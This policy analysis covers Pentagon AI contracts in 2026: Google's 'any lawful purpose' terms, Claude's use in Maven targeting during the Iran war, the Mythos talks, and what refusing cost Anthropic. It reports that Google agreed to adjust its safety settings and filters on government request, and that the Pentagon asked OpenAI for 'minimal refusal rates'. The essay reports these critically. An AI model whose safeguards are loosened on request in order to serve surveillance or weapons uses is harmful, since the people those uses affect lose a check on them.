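Google's contract is the best test of OpenAI's hope that its own terms would become a standard. The public knows the wording only from a report in The Information, which relied on one unnamed person. *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon for defense works*, a Reuters story in Business Standard, summarises that report. The contract allows "any lawful government purpose". The two sides also agree that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Google gets no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

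Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thought the phrase "should not be used for" had no legal force. He explained in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* that the phrase marks a use as unwelcome, but the Pentagon would not breach the contract by going ahead. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, added that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person between the identification of a target and the order to fire. The contract's wording is also ambiguous because the words about human oversight come at the end of the sentence. A government lawyer could apply them to surveillance as well as weapons and argue that mass surveillance is acceptable with a supervisor in charge.

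Google's terms are looser than OpenAI's in that Google has promised to change its filters on request, whereas OpenAI says it controls its own classifiers. So OpenAI's agreement did not set a minimum for the next large supplier. Emil Michael told CNBC that guardrails were "negotiable" with all the companies, which had different views about them. This suggests that each company got roughly what it was willing to press for.

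Blaming OpenAI for Google's terms would be unfair, because Google had dropped its public pledges on weapons and surveillance a year earlier and had accepted the Pentagon's clause for GenAI.mil before OpenAI did. The April contract seems to go a little further than those earlier terms because it at least names the two uses. The public argument in February probably contributed to this, but outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic's refusal, OpenAI's contract or Google's own employees deserve the credit.

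None of the eight companies has published its full classified agreement. By early September, The Intercept's lawsuit had produced a classified-network contract for only one of them, OpenAI. In one released document, the Pentagon asked OpenAI for "minimal refusal rates", wording that OpenAI says it rejected. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said in TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* that the phrase probably meant few or no safeguards on the model. If the Pentagon made the same request of the other suppliers, their answers are not public.

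### Claude's continued use during the Iran war

Hegseth had ordered Anthropic's removal within six months, by late August. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and that all the work on Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, had moved "months ago" (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the Pentagon announced that it no longer used any Anthropic products.

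But people familiar with the work told the BBC that, the week before the October statement, the Pentagon had still been using Claude for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran, and that the model was embedded in Maven. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, which carries the BBC's report, describes how analysts used Maven to gather satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other language models to identify possible targets. Officials also used the technology to write one-page briefs for their superiors.

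Either Michael and the BBC's sources were describing different parts of Maven, or one account is wrong. Michael had reason to make the move look easy. The BBC's sources included former officials and contractors, some of whom may have known only the systems they had worked on. Only the Pentagon's usage records could settle the matter.

The Pentagon took longer to remove Claude than Hegseth had allowed. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said the delay showed that tools like Claude are "not just plug and play". This supports the Pentagon's worry about depending on one supplier. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic.

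Anthropic did not withdraw its model during an operation, which was what the Pentagon most feared from a supplier. There is no public sign that the company obstructed the military in the war that began the day after the government punished it. Goodwill is only one possible reason. In his order of 27 February, Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out, and Anthropic could not have switched off the models it had already delivered. But Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with a transition before Trump made the threat. The public does not know whether Claude refused any military requests during the war.

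It is also unclear whether the Pentagon ended up with worse tools. Federal News Network reported in May that people across the government widely considered Anthropic's products better than its competitors', and that military users had been slow to give them up. By September Michael was saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. An official who paid for Claude at home told Vincent that it did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official also said they could not build agents on GenAI.mil or use it inside an inbox, so the gap may have been due more to limited access than to the quality of the models.

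The Pentagon's move to several suppliers will probably outlast the dispute. In the earlier inequality, a supplier's influence depends on *L*, the harm to the Pentagon from losing that supplier. If several models can do the same work, *L* falls for OpenAI and Google as well as Anthropic, and an objection from any of them has less influence. Anthropic's refusal may therefore have made the next refusal less effective. However, the Pentagon was already moving towards several suppliers, having signed agreements with four developers in July 2025.

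### The Mythos talks

Trump said of Anthropic in February that the government would "not do business with them again", but within six weeks several agencies were discussing a new Anthropic model. On 7 April the company announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, later gave government partners access, and committed substantial resources to securing critical software at no cost to its national security customers.

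On 17 April Amodei met senior White House officials, including Susie Wiles, the president's chief of staff. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) reported that Trump then told CNBC a deal with Anthropic was "possible". Press reports cited by the court said that the NSA and NASA began deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model, around the same time, and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it. If the reports are right, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying the model about six weeks after the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

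Michael said in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and repair software flaws. That explanation is plausible. Finding software flaws involves neither domestic surveillance nor autonomous weapons, so officials' interest in Mythos does not show that they accepted either of Anthropic's limits. But they probably would not have put an Anthropic model on sensitive systems if they had believed the company was likely to sabotage its products.

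This slightly strengthens the firm-line view. A developer that refuses some uses can keep a government's interest if it has something the government badly needs and can't easily get elsewhere. A company with an ordinary model might not have been invited. The episode may also explain the thaw that OpenAI had hoped its own agreement would bring. Relations between Anthropic and the White House improved after Mythos appeared, nearly six weeks after OpenAI signed, and by early October Trump was calling Amodei "great" and "fantastic".

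On 20 November, the Pentagon's Michael said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that its terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. But Anthropic was already insisting on only two limits by February. Michael may have been referring to its older or commercial terms.

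When the interviewer asked whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied, "Not for sort of war activities," and then ruled out supply chain work and the uses Anthropic refuses. That answer is narrower than the October statement that all use had stopped. It would be consistent with using Mythos for cyber defence, though he did not say this was happening.

### No known breach of either company's limits

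By early December no public account had documented a use that crossed Anthropic's or OpenAI's limits, or one that those limits had prevented. The reported use that came closest to crossing them was the use of Claude to identify possible targets in Iran. According to the BBC's sources, the model made suggestions and people further up the chain of command received the results. This would not violate the weapons limit if a person made the final decision.

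This silence is weak evidence that the limits held. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that the Pentagon crossed one of the lines, and that the public would learn of a breach within nine months only 10% of the time. Hearing nothing should lower the observer's estimate only slightly:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 28%

The 10% figure could easily be too high. The NSA collected Americans' phone records for years before Snowden revealed it, and that program involved far more data and people than a single request to a model.

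Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can yet identify anyone its approach has protected. The Pentagon denied that it wanted either use. If that was true, there was nothing for either company's limits to prevent, and the dispute was about who has the authority to decide which uses are allowed. If it was false, the evidence would be classified.

### What refusing cost Anthropic

In the California case, Anthropic estimated that if the full designation and the boycott by military contractors stood, its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers would fall by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". For comparison, when Anthropic raised money from investors that February, it put its revenue at an annual rate of about $14 billion.

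These figures were forecasts, and Judge Lin's injunction of 26 March stopped the wider boycott before it had run for a month. The losses Anthropic could document by then were smaller. More than a hundred business customers had raised concerns with it about the designation. One partner, whose contract with Anthropic was worth several million dollars a year, had replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. The FDA is a civilian agency, so that loss suggests the government's action was frightening companies well outside defence.

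Anthropic still claims that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in missed business. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian account based partly on Reuters and Al Jazeera, points out that no court has tested the figure. Even so, the company raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November, the most any company has raised in a stock market listing. The shares closed their first day 17% above the offer price but lost most of that gain in early trading the next day.

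A company can grow quickly and still lose a lot of money by refusing to sign, because the cost is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned otherwise. Suppose its revenue rises from $14 billion to $50 billion in a year, but would have reached $53 billion if it had signed. Refusing cost it $3 billion, even though its revenue more than tripled. Demand for AI was rising quickly in 2026, and Anthropic would probably have grown whatever it told the Pentagon, so its growth alone doesn't show that refusing cost it little.

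Counting only the lost contracts could instead overstate the cost of refusing, because some of Anthropic's growth may have come from people who admired the refusal, such as the ChatGPT users who switched to Claude in early March. Anthropic's accounts alone cannot separate these effects, because they don't show how the company would have done that year without the dispute.

The California court's protection also limited the harm to Anthropic, which could not have counted on getting that protection. A smaller developer that depended on defence work might have gone out of business before a judge ruled. Anthropic's success is therefore a poor guide to how refusing would affect other suppliers.

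The dispute also affected government contractors. Their trade associations told Judge Lin that members were having to re-engineer products that contained Claude. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling in September, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warned that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models in federal work remain exposed to legal risk and disruption.

### Employees and the public

The firm-line view depended on other suppliers holding similar limits, and employees at Google and OpenAI pushed for this. Their joint letter had nearly 900 signatures by 10 March. The Decoder later reported that more than 900 Google employees had publicly asked their company to support Anthropic's limits.

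In April more than 600 Google employees, many of them from its DeepMind research laboratory, wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. They wanted Google to reject all classified work, because the company's own representatives could not know how the military used its models. This went further than Anthropic, which was willing to do classified work under two limits. Google signed its classified contract on the day the employees wrote.

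In 2018 thousands of employees signed the petition against Project Maven, and Google let the contract end. Fewer signed the April 2026 letter, which may partly explain why it failed, but by then Google's main competitors were also selling to the Pentagon, and Google no longer had a public pledge for employees to hold it to. The signatures also don't show what the rest of Google's large workforce thought, since some people may have stayed silent because they feared for their jobs and others because they supported the contract.

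Caitlin Kalinowski resigned from OpenAI in March over the way the company had reached its agreement. In June a Google director resigned over that company's Pentagon contracts, in protest at a management that had "lost its moral compass" (Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). There is no public sign that either departure changed a contract. The resignations show that some senior insiders found engagement unacceptable, but they are little evidence of whether it works.

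Public opinion is harder to judge. Claude's rise to the top of Apple's download chart showed that some people sympathised with Anthropic, but publicity alone can increase downloads. The NBC exit poll in November asked about AI and data centres together, so its result combines worries about electricity bills, jobs and other issues. Voters who want stricter rules for AI might also want Congress, the Pentagon or Anthropic to set them.

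### Whether the punishment silenced other companies

Judge Lin found that the punishment would deter others from speaking, relying partly on briefs from 38 AI workers and from contractors' trade associations. These briefs were mostly evidence of what people feared, and they came from groups that wanted Anthropic to win.

Reactions afterwards were mixed. Technology companies publicly supported Anthropic's lawsuit, and the Google employees wrote their April letter well after the government had punished Anthropic. But a company risks much less by supporting a competitor in court than by turning down the Pentagon. None of the eight companies in the May announcement is known to have refused the lawful-use standard.

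Fear of punishment may explain why some companies accepted the Pentagon's terms, but it cannot explain Google's and xAI's first agreements, which came before the government had punished anyone. Those two companies may have wanted the business, or agreed with the Pentagon that legal limits were enough. If another supplier prepared an objection and then decided not to raise it, the only record may be in its lawyers' files.

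Anthropic's opponents have also begun to use its safety warnings against it. In November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, citing the company's statements about the threats posed by frontier AI (Foretek 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). If courts accept that argument, a developer that warns the public about its models will give the government evidence for excluding it. Companies that want government contracts would then have a reason to say less about what can go wrong, and the Pentagon would lose some of the candid advice it needs to use the models safely.
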